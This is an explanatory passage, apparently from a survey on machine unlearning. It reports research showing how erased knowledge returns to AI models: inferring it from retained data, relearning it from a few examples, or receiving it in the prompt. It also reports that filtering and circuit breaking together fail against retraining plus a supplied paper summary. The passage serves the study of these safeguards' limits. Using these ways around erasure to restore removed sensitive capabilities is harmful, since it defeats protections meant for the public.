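A model that lacks a concept can still produce it, for example by assembling it from related knowledge. TOFU's retrained model never trained on the authors to be forgotten, yet correct answers about them had a surprisal of only 0.5 to 2 nats, against about 8 for answers to new kinds of questions. The model had evidently learned from the other authors what such answers look like. Yang and Yeung's check rejected every unlearned model on TOFU because it required higher surprisal than even retraining produces. They prove that when a model can infer a forgotten fact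 from retained data, no method that uses never-learned facts for comparison can reliably determine how much forgetting is enough.

A developer could also try to remove the related knowledge, but this soon runs into the Spiderman problem again. Removing more knowledge leaves the model less able to assemble the erased concept, but also makes it less useful for related concepts.

Someone can also teach the model the concept, as Ren and colleagues taught Blank Canvas Diffusion to imitate artists from at most 50 works each. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted far more training, but that training covered a broad body of technical knowledge. An artist's style or a face takes much less to learn, so deletion protects less against someone who has a few examples. The tests of distillation, weight distance and minor directions used language models and image classifiers, so they don't show how much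 training an image generator could resist before relearning a concept.

The easiest way to give a model back the missing information is to put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each answerable from the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models had never learned the material, but they did well when given the summary. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the summary, because that method interferes with how a model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. Suppression therefore worked in this test where deletion couldn't, and the two worked well together. Neither method, alone or combined, held up when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

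How much this matters depends on the purpose of the erasure. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper to give the model could also read it themselves, so the model's help is likely to be limited. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this by leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model and supplying it from a database only to trusted users.
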